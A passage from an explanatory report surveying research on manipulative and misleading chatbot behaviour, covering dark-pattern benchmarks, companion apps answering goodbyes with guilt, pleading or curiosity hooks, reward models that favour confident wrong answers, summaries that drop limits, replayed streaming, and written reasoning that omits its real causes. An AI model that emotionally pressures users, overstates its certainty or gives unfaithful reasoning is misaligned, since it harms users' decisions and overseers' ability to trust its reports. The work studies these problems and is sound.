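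DarkBench defends including harmful generation on the grounds that it has no benefits and that a test for chatbots should cover risks that older lists of website tricks missed. To support using models as judges, it cites earlier research in which models labelled text as well as people did, and notes that the broad trends were similar for all three judges. These arguments support using DarkBench to compare models under identical conditions and to find replies that deserve a closer look, but they don't show that its percentages measure how often chatbots manipulate people.

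A follow-up confirms how much the percentages depend on the test. For *DarkBench+*, Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and tried them on nearly 40 models, mostly from 2025. They added four categories, including "substantive evasion", which means dodging a hard question while seeming to answer it, and exploiting a user's admitted lack of knowledge. The other two concern misleading displays of reasoning and apply only to models that show their reasoning. Three judge models voted on each reply, and human experts checked about 23% of the dataset.

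The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 12% in English with its reasoning mode on, and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 44%. User retention remained common, at about 75% in English, but anthropomorphism had fallen to 2%.

Both teams tested Llama 3 70B, an open model whose published version doesn't change. DarkBench put its anthropomorphism rate at 60%, or 37% by the strictest judge, while Liu and colleagues put it at 0% in English. If both teams used the same release, most of that gap must come from the prompts and the scoring, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that newer models have stopped posing as people. Liu and colleagues also excluded replies in which a model refused to answer on safety grounds, which makes cautious models look worse because a refusal would usually count as a clean reply. Both sets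 of scores cover models released between 2023 and 2025 and do not rank today's assistants.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Kran and colleagues left confirmshaming out of DarkBench partly because they thought chatbots rarely put that kind of emotional pressure on people. In the same year, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found similar pressure in companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support.

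One study looked at what happens when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half in the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can still reply before they do.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. It exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion before sending a goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the replies and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of those from five of the apps, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, others hinted at something the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

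To measure the effect, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five lines taken from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

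| Jessie's reply | Average further stay | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "One more thing" before you go | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains of an early exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

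All five lines kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The curiosity hook had the largest effect, adding about 80 seconds. Part of this effect is almost built in, since people told there is "one more thing" will naturally ask what it is. When De Freitas and colleagues tested the hook again on 1,160 people, those who received it reported more curiosity but no more enjoyment. The hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

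The guilt appeals also kept people talking, but apparently not by making them feel guilty, since people who felt guiltier did not stay longer. Some people wrote back because they were angry and wanted to object. Others were being polite. One person who had already said goodbye told the pleading chatbot to "take care of yourself too". In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 43% of participants answered courteously and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

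This is better evidence of manipulation than a benchmark label, because people had said they were leaving and then, on average, took longer to leave. They lost only about a minute in a paid study, and nobody has yet measured how months of such goodbyes affect lonely people. It is less clear whether the hook also deceives. It implies that the companion already has something to tell the user, but a language model can write that sentence without having settled on anything, just as it can agree to pick a secret number without picking one.

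Pleading and grabbing made people far more inclined to quit the app, but the curiosity hook did not. Nor did it make them more likely to warn others or to think that the company deserved a lawsuit. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such hooks escape notice. But participants rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they may have noticed it and not minded much. As with the mild tricks in the data protection experiment, the company keeps the benefit without visible backlash.

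De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps because these sell a relationship, so the results may not carry over to general assistants such as ChatGPT. They also could not tell whether the clingy goodbyes came from developers' instructions or from training, for example if it rewarded long conversations. Developers can easily delete an instruction, but to remove a trained behavior they must first find it and then test enough goodbyes to be sure it is gone.

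## Smoothed uncertainty and dropped qualifications

Training can also produce overconfident wording without anyone at the company asking for it. Users are less likely to notice this than a clingy goodbye, because an overconfident answer looks just like a good one. An assistant smooths over uncertainty when it words an answer more confidently than its reliability on the question warrants. The laptop buyer's "14 days" would be an example if the assistant often gets such questions wrong. Summaries can similarly overstate a finding by leaving out the limits stated in the source.

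### From scores to wording

The scores a language model gives to possible next pieces of text give some indication of whether an answer is right. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. If C then has 0.46, the model's internal confidence in C is 46%. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false".

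Users see only the wording, which depends heavily on later training. Companies collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced the loss of caveats to raters' dislike of hedges rather than any special liking for emphatic certainty. That dislike would push assistants towards plain statements that express neither confidence nor doubt, which is how they mostly answer.

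*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) showed that reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in five newer reward models, including the leader on a public ranking. The test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of both right and wrong answers. A sensible scorer that knows the subject would rank direct right answers highest, followed by hedged right, hedged wrong and direct wrong ones. All five models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. An assistant trained with such a model gets more reward for sounding sure even when it is wrong, so training rewards the user's false belief, as the working definition of deception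 requires.

Preference training may not be the only cause, though. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that after a model writes an answer, it writes the explanation that best fits it, and that its explanation of a guess is therefore as confident as its explanation of a fact.

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) looked for the mechanism behind overconfident answers in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one of their puzzles, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one. The right answer is that it might be. They searched for patterns of internal activity that pushed the model towards "is" or "might". A small, dedicated group of patterns produced "might", while the model answered "is"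 by default, with no such group behind it. Boosting 20 of the uncertainty patterns corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers. Suppressing them cut the share of rightly uncertain answers from 99% to zero, while suppressing the corresponding certainty patterns changed nothing.

If models assert by default, some overconfidence comes from a weak override of that default, not from any reward for misleading people. The working definition would count that part as error rather than deception. Evidence from one small model isn't enough to tell how large that part is. A provider could estimate it better by comparing its own models before and after preference training, which outsiders usually can't do.

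### Measuring the mismatch

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often answers turn out to be right. Of all the answers that get 45% confidence, 45 in 100 should be correct. The usual measure of how far confidence misses is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into M bins by confidence, compare average confidence with the share of right answers in each bin, and average the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

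$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,conf(B_m) - acc(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, conf is the average confidence in them and acc is the share that are right. The confidence can be the model's or the user's.

The calibration gap is the average probability that users give to answers being right, minus the share that are right:

$$Gap = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

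In this formula, h_i is the user's probability for answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Steyvers and colleagues use the same name for a related quantity, the difference between the users' calibration and the model's own.)

Suppose a user is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which 24 are right. The user is overconfident by 20 points in the first bin and underconfident by 10 points in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. The calibration gap is 0.74 − 0.66 = 0.08, because the underconfidence cancels part of the overconfidence. ECE measures how far the user's confidence is from accuracy on average, and the sign of the gap shows whether the user is overconfident or underconfident overall.

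A calibrated user may still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is 70% sure of every answer has an ECE of zero if 70% of them are right, but can't tell which answers to check. Researchers measure this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

Steyvers and colleagues compared models and people on these measures. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants, who saw only the words, scored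 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions, participants were mostly too confident in the models' answers.

The researchers picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Everyday questions would leave less room for overconfidence, and current models would get many more of the same questions right. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to today's assistants. The low AUCs are more worrying, since they suggest that ordinary explanations do very little to help readers spot wrong answers, however few there are.

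In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Their confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An assistant can therefore raise a user's confidence by writing more, without stating anything false.

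### What the gap costs

Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time but words its answers so that users believe it is right 90% of the time. Acting on a wrong answer costs $100, and a check that catches any error costs $15. Users expect to lose an average of $10 (10% of $100) on each answer they don't check, so they skip the $15 check. They actually lose an average of $30 (30% of $100) per answer, when checking would have cost $15.

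In general, if an answer is right with probability p, an error costs L and a check costs c, checking pays when

$$(1-p)\,L > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With these prices, checking is worthwhile only if answers are right less than 85% of the time. The wording harms users because it leads them to believe the answers are 90% reliable, so they skip a check that the actual rate of 70% would justify. If a check cost $40, users would be right to skip it at either rate, so the same overconfidence would cost them nothing and would not be material. Too much doubt can also cost money. If answers are right 95% of the time but hedges lead users to believe the rate is 80%, they will pay $15 for a check to avoid an expected loss of $5.

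Knowing which answers are doubtful helps even more. Suppose the 70% average combines two equal groups of answers, one right 95% of the time and the other 45%. A user who could tell them apart would check only the second group. Averaged over all the answers, checking would cost $7.50 per answer and the remaining errors $2.50, for a total of $10. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes would at best get users to check everything, at $15 per answer.

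### Asking a model how sure it is

An assistant's stated confidence may be no more reliable than its answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the confidence that small open models reported with their internal probabilities and their accuracy. On a hard exam with ten options per question, the five main models got only 16% to 29% right. Their reported confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the internal probability of the same answers. On easier tests, results were mixed, but reported confidence was typically about as well calibrated as the internal probabilities, or better. Reported confidence was therefore least reliable on questions that the models mostly couldn't answer, where a user most needs a warning.

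Larger models seem to do better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 99 trivia questions and state a confidence with each answer. The stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94, but these figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors. When the researchers asked again for confidence in the same answers, in equivalent words, the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. Someone using the 85% rule above would therefore sometimes check an answer, or not check it, because of how a hidden instruction was worded.

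A model that can report useful confidence may still not do so unless asked. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots a passage from a news article and asked for details such as the article's headline and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

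The answer format also affects how often a model overstates its certainty. In Mazzaccara and colleagues' box puzzles with no certain answer, Qwen3-4B wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in ordinary words, and in 27% when "I don't know" was the only way to express doubt. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), it wrongly chose 5 in 80% of cases.

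### What "very likely" means

A different problem with ordinary words is that writer and reader may attach different probabilities to them. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Their interpretation also depends on what is at stake. A "possible" case of deafness sounds more likely to them than a "possible" case of insomnia, even when the two conditions are equally common.

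*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how people interpret phrases such as "very likely" with how reliable a model's answers are when it uses them. For people, the researchers combined psychology studies covering 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. For GPT-4o, they had the model answer science questions using such phrases, then calculated the number for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right.

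| Phrase | How people read it | Best-fitting value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

A reader who interpreted GPT-4o's "very likely" in the usual sense would be far too confident, while "I think", which sounds weaker, indicated a higher chance of being correct. The individual values should be treated cautiously, because a value of zero for "likely" is hard to believe and "very likely" has the same value, 0.355, as two unrelated phrases. The values for the rarer phrases are therefore probably based on very few examples. Results on school maths problems support the broader point, since interpreting GPT-4o's phrases as people do predicted its correctness worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.41, and using values fitted to the model raised the AUC to about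 0.6.

Kim and colleagues showed in 2024 that the wording of a hedge, including first-person forms such as "I'm not sure, but", affects how much people trust and rely on an answer. Developers therefore can't assume that two hedges that seem equally strong will affect users in the same way.

### From belief to reliance

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages, and told them to include an expression of certainty or doubt. They then counted how often answers with a strong expression of certainty, such as "I am 100% sure", were wrong. For GPT-4o, the error rate ranged from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, it averaged 49%.

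Next, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages paired with English. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". They then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The researchers multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and relied on.

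| Language | Relied on strong wording | GPT-4o's strong answers that were wrong | Wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying error figures from exam questions by reliance figures from geography trivia. It assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. This is reasonable here because participants saw only the opening words, but in real use an answer's content might sometimes reveal an error.

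The Japanese results show why adding hedges may not be enough. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where weak expressions made up 59% of the total. But the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is so common in Japanese conversation that it carries less of a warning, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedges.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on plain answers, which express no level of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. "The answer is Tarawa" may be more persuasive than "I'm absolutely certain it's Tarawa", perhaps because insisting on certainty raises the possibility of doubt. If so, dropping every confidence marker is not neutral, and removing words such as "definitely" would do little to correct users' beliefs.

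### Summaries that lose their limits

A summary can be overconfident even when it doesn't mention confidence. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary could broaden a claim: dropping the limits on who or what a finding covered, restating a past-tense result as a general truth in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

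In one trial, for example, young people with type 2 diabetes took the drug dulaglutide once a week. Over 26 weeks, it controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo but had no effect on their body mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. The summary omitted the comparison with a placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

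Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to state a broad conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated one, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, a difference of 45 percentage points. Across different instructions, the difference ranged from 26 to 73 points for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Specialists' summaries of medical articles for a journal's digest also did not differ significantly from the originals, and the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries of the same articles than in the specialists'.

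Instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them worse and roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's excess of broad conclusions rose from 26 to 67 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. A user who asks for accuracy might therefore get a less accurate summary and trust it more.

The study counted changes in wording but didn't measure what readers came to believe, and some of the changes are trivial. Few people would act differently on reading that coffee "does not" increase one kind of irregular heartbeat instead of "did not". The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference training is again the cause, because raters may like confident answers that seem to apply to everyone. They didn't test this, but it fits what Fein and colleagues found in reward models.

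Readers may broaden the claims further. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Some were "generics", statements without a qualifier like "some" or "most", such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Laypeople took generics to apply to more people, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated the statements higher still, although the researchers had predicted that they would rate them lower than laypeople did. A scientist may intend a generic narrowly and expect readers to supply the limits, but neither the models nor the public are likely to do so.

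Some of a paper's qualifications are already missing from the text an assistant receives. Assistants often summarise from the abstract because they can't open the full article. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study covered one model and one publisher. Abstracts may also be getting bolder. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, while assertive language stayed level. We would expect this if writing assistants were deleting researchers' caveats, although other changes in the field could have contributed.

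### When an idealised explanation helps

Dropping limits isn't always a mistake. An idealised explanation deliberately includes something false to make the rest easier to understand. Steyvers and colleagues used an exam question that asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity, and the usual textbook treatment ignores friction. Real tracks have friction, but it has almost no effect in the instant of a collision, so the student still learns something true about momentum. An engineer who used the same treatment to work out where the carts will stop would wrongly conclude that they never do.

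An idealisation helps if what it leaves out makes little difference to the reader's question, and if the reader knows or can easily find out when the omission would matter. Physics teachers meet the second condition by telling students to ignore friction, but assistants seldom tell readers what their summaries leave out.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can make science easier to follow, and that the evidence supports some of them. The broad summary is enough for someone who only wants to know what dulaglutide is for. But a parent who hopes the drug will help a child lose weight needs the result for body mass index, and a doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know that the trial compared dulaglutide only with a placebo. The assistant often can't tell which of these people is asking, but it can drop the dosing schedule and keep the one or two limits most likely to change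 someone's decision.

Smoothed uncertainty is harder to defend on these grounds. Unlike ignoring friction, deleting "I'm not sure" shortens the explanation by a few words without making the collision easier to understand.

### The case for plain answers, and designs that meet it

The better defence of plain answers is that hedged ones have problems of their own. Users may stop noticing hedges that appear everywhere. The Japanese results are consistent with this, although they reflect the habits of a language rather than months of using one over-cautious assistant. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to probability, such as politeness towards a superior or fear of blame, as Ulmer and colleagues point out. A caveat on every answer may do more to protect the provider than to inform the user. A hedge also harms users if it leads them to reject a right answer or check it needlessly.

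Numbers can mislead users in a different way. Most people take a friend's 65% chance of rain as a rough guess, but a figure from a machine can look like a measurement. Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust a precise number too much even if the system is well calibrated on average. Still, the user with the $15 check needs a number, because they can't tell from "fairly sure" whether confidence in an answer is above or below 85%.

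These objections apply to hedging everything, but an assistant could instead hedge only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with data from their second experiment. They set two confidence thresholds and kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" below the lower threshold. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they recognised the doubtful answers but didn't know enough to correct them. A warning is therefore much more useful if it comes with a way to check the answer, such as a link to the relevant rule.

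Developers could also correct the reward models used in training. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged from direct answers, and removed it before the model calculated its score. The reward models then scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. The same method worked poorly on sycophancy, which seems to be more entangled with the other qualities reward models measure.

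An assistant could also use its confidence level without showing it to the user. Meyer and colleagues recommend treating low confidence as a trigger for checking an outside source. The assistant could look up the rule before it replies, which would justify giving the user an answer without hedges. Asking the model the same question several times is a weaker substitute, because the model can repeat its mistake. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra attempts gave the same wrong answer.

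Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers quietly add an instruction for the model to report results in the past tense when it summarizes. They also recommend turning down the setting that controls how random the model's wording is. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the lowest value than at a typical one, but most chat products don't let users change the setting.

Often the most useful qualification is a condition the answer depends on, rather than a level of confidence. The laptop buyer would gain little from "I think you have 14 days" or "You have 14 days (87% confident)", because neither mentions such a condition. "You have 14 days from delivery, unless you bought it for a business" is only a few words longer than the original, and it tells a business buyer, who would otherwise have lost money, that the 14 days don't apply.

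## Streaming text, delays and visible thinking

Readers who can't tell from the wording whether an answer is right may look for other clues, such as how much work the assistant seems to have done. Most assistants provide such clues by streaming text, or showing it piece by piece as the model writes it, and many first show a "thinking" label or passages of reasoning. Some of these displays report what the system is doing, while others give users a false idea of what it did.

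### The labor illusion

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested whether people value a service more when they can watch it work. They built a mock travel website and had 266 people search for the same trip. Some got results at once. Others waited 10 to 60 seconds while watching either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices.

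People who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Longer waits tended to lower the ratings in both groups. In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one and chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute, compared with 42% and 23% when it showed only a bar.

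Buell and Norton tested whether people valued the service more simply because the list taught them that it searched widely. They showed some people about 100 site names before a 30-second wait with only the bar. On average, these people thought the service had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the running list thought it had searched 28. Yet the people who saw the names beforehand valued the service less, at 4.49 against 5.13. Buell and Norton suggest that visible effort makes customers grateful, and that grateful customers give higher ratings. Their data fit this, but they measured effort, gratitude and value in the same questionnaire, so it is hard to know which came first.

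The experiment also varied how much work the site appeared to do. It searched either 3 or 36 sites and found the same best flight. The display significantly affected perceived value, but the number of sites did not. The amount of work may still matter, because the display added about 0.7 points when the site searched 36 sites and a nonsignificant 0.2 when it searched 3. With 116 participants, the experiment was too small to establish whether that difference was real.

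The display can also backfire. On a mock dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got an unattractive match rated the service 2.47, compared with 3.24 among those who got an equally unattractive match immediately.

Buell and Norton distinguish the labor illusion, the customer's impression of effort, from "operational transparency", which reveals work that a service really does. A travel site that needs 15 seconds to search and lists the airlines as it searches them creates that impression honestly. If the site needs only one second and plays an animation for the other 14, it is doing what TurboTax did with its tax checks. Buell and Norton say this "moves closer to an ethical boundary" and that companies risk being caught.

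### An arena that replayed old answers

Chatbot users usually see work being done by watching the answer itself appear. Streaming exists so that they can start reading sooner, but it also lets them watch the text take shape. An operator that reuses stored answers to save money can show the same text all at once, so users no longer see it take shape.

The French culture ministry did this by accident on compar:IA, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Its designers expected faster answers to seem more reliable, if speed mattered at all. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to opening questions. When a visitor asked a model a question it had answered in the past 48 hours, the site randomly either replayed a stored answer or had the model write a new one. The programmers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, with the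 text arriving in about fifteen pieces. But a server flaw cut short the pauses between them, so the typical replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used the draw as an experiment and analysed 1,005 votes that picked a winner instead of declaring a tie. Replays won only 22% of the time against fresh answers. Among answers to the same question, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

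Stored and new answers might differ in quality, so the researchers also compared results for 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters could also attach descriptions to their votes. They were 23 percentage points less likely to call a text complete when it was a replay, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

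Stale answers don't explain this, since the penalty was almost as large when questions that depend on the date were excluded. Part of the reason seems to be that the answer beside the replay was visibly still under way. Visitors could give any answer a thumbs-up, and they did so 5.6% of the time in conversations with two fresh answers. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer, but still 1.4 points lower when both answers were replays.

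The comparison of identical texts was not fully random, because most of them sometimes appeared outside the draw. But the gap was similar for the 44 texts that were always eligible and for the draw as a whole. The bigger limitation is that a replay changes several things at once. Voters may have inferred that the model made less effort, or they may have skimmed a block of text that they would have read more carefully as it gradually appeared. The descriptions can't show which happened. They were optional and came with the vote, so voters may have used "incorrect" to justify their choice without judging any fact.

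The questions were also unusual. The draw applied only to questions that visitors repeated, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of eligible answers. Many were as simple as asking for the capital of France. Someone who brings a long, personal question to a commercial assistant may react differently.

### What waiting adds

Chen and colleagues tested whether people prefer answers that take longer to write, as they might if they credit visible effort. The study used 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were fresh, and drew on delays that occurred when a model's provider was congested, which were unrelated to the question. Slower answers did not win detectably more or less often. The estimated effect of doubling the time ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

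Doubling the wait lowered the chance that someone asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%, and most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations. In a collection of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, slower replies also made people less likely to continue. Some of the people who stopped may already have had their answer, so asking fewer questions isn't always worse for the user.

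A laboratory study seems to point the other way. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 Americans use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. Each person waited the same 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to begin, and all answers then streamed at the same speed. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.8 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, while those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated them 6.1. People also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay didn't change how much people trusted the answers or how many messages they sent.

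Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 63 said it made little or no difference. After 20 seconds, one participant wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

The two studies are compatible because they changed different parts of the wait. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word but kept the writing speed constant, whereas congestion slowed the whole process, including the writing. Each participant in Tan's study also experienced only one delay, so they had nothing to compare it with.

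Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow the tools' responses, while Chen and colleagues say their results don't support adding delay to make answers seem thoughtful. Chen and colleagues' position looks stronger. Participants in the laboratory study sent five or six messages each, so lengthening the delay from 2 to 9 seconds would add about 40 seconds of waiting per user and only slightly improve their impression of the same model. A pause could help people who use it to think, but only five participants mentioned doing so.

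### Should a stored answer pretend to type?

Replaying a stored answer at typing speed is harder to judge than adding an empty pause. compar:IA's programmers intended to do it, and Chen and colleagues think it deserves testing. The replay might correct a bias against instant answers or give a false impression of effort.

One argument for streaming text that was already written is that it corrects a bias. People voted the same words incorrect more often when they appeared all at once, so an instant display may itself give readers a false belief about the answer. The model did write the text, just earlier. If a steady pace makes the text easier to follow, choosing that pace is no more deceptive than choosing a readable font. Few people would act differently if they learned that the model had written "Paris" an hour ago.

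However, the animation suggests that the model is working on this user's question now. Tan and colleagues apply Adar's framework to such timing and point out that users can't readily check how long the processing took. They also cite research that uses the term "performative deliberation" for hesitation and slow pacing that simulate thought. The provider saves the cost of a new answer and keeps the better rating that a new answer would have earned.

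The false belief can also affect the user's decisions, for example if the shop has changed its terms since the laptop buyer's "14 days" was saved. Slow typing also wastes the time of a reader who only needs the last line.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people would see an answer unfold at a readable pace, while others would wait just as long but see most of the same text arrive in a final burst. Half the readers would learn that software sets the pace independently of the model's work. If the unfolding text kept its advantage among those readers, people would probably be responding to easier reading, and the operator could keep the pace and disclose it. If the advantage shrank, at least part of it would have come from a false belief about effort.

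Even in that case, users who mark down instant answers would still be misjudging the text, and a "saved answer" label might make this worse. But an operator can counter that mistake honestly, for example by linking to the rule the answer relies on. A typing animation would be much easier to defend if the screen also showed the answer's date and a button to display the full text immediately. Users could then get the text at a comfortable pace without being misled about when the model wrote it.

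### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them with hard problems. Some assistants show this text to users, while others show a reasoning summary, a shorter version that a model writes for display. Both the original reasoning and the summary can leave out details, and even a perfect summary can't include what was missing from the original.

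Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. A common test is to plant a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the remark, its reasoning has left out the reason for the switch. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study that found three reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary models, though the study tested only hints of this kind. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning can appear faithful and still omit key factors.

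Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. One sign is a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a different plausible argument each time. Something other than the stated arguments, perhaps a leaning towards "yes", must have influenced at least one answer. A user who asks only one of the questions sees a sensible argument and has no reason to doubt it. The paper found that models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

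Written reasoning can also continue after the outcome is largely settled. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answering multiple-choice questions. At successive points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways: training a small program to read it from the model's internal activity, interrupting the model and making it answer immediately, and asking another model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

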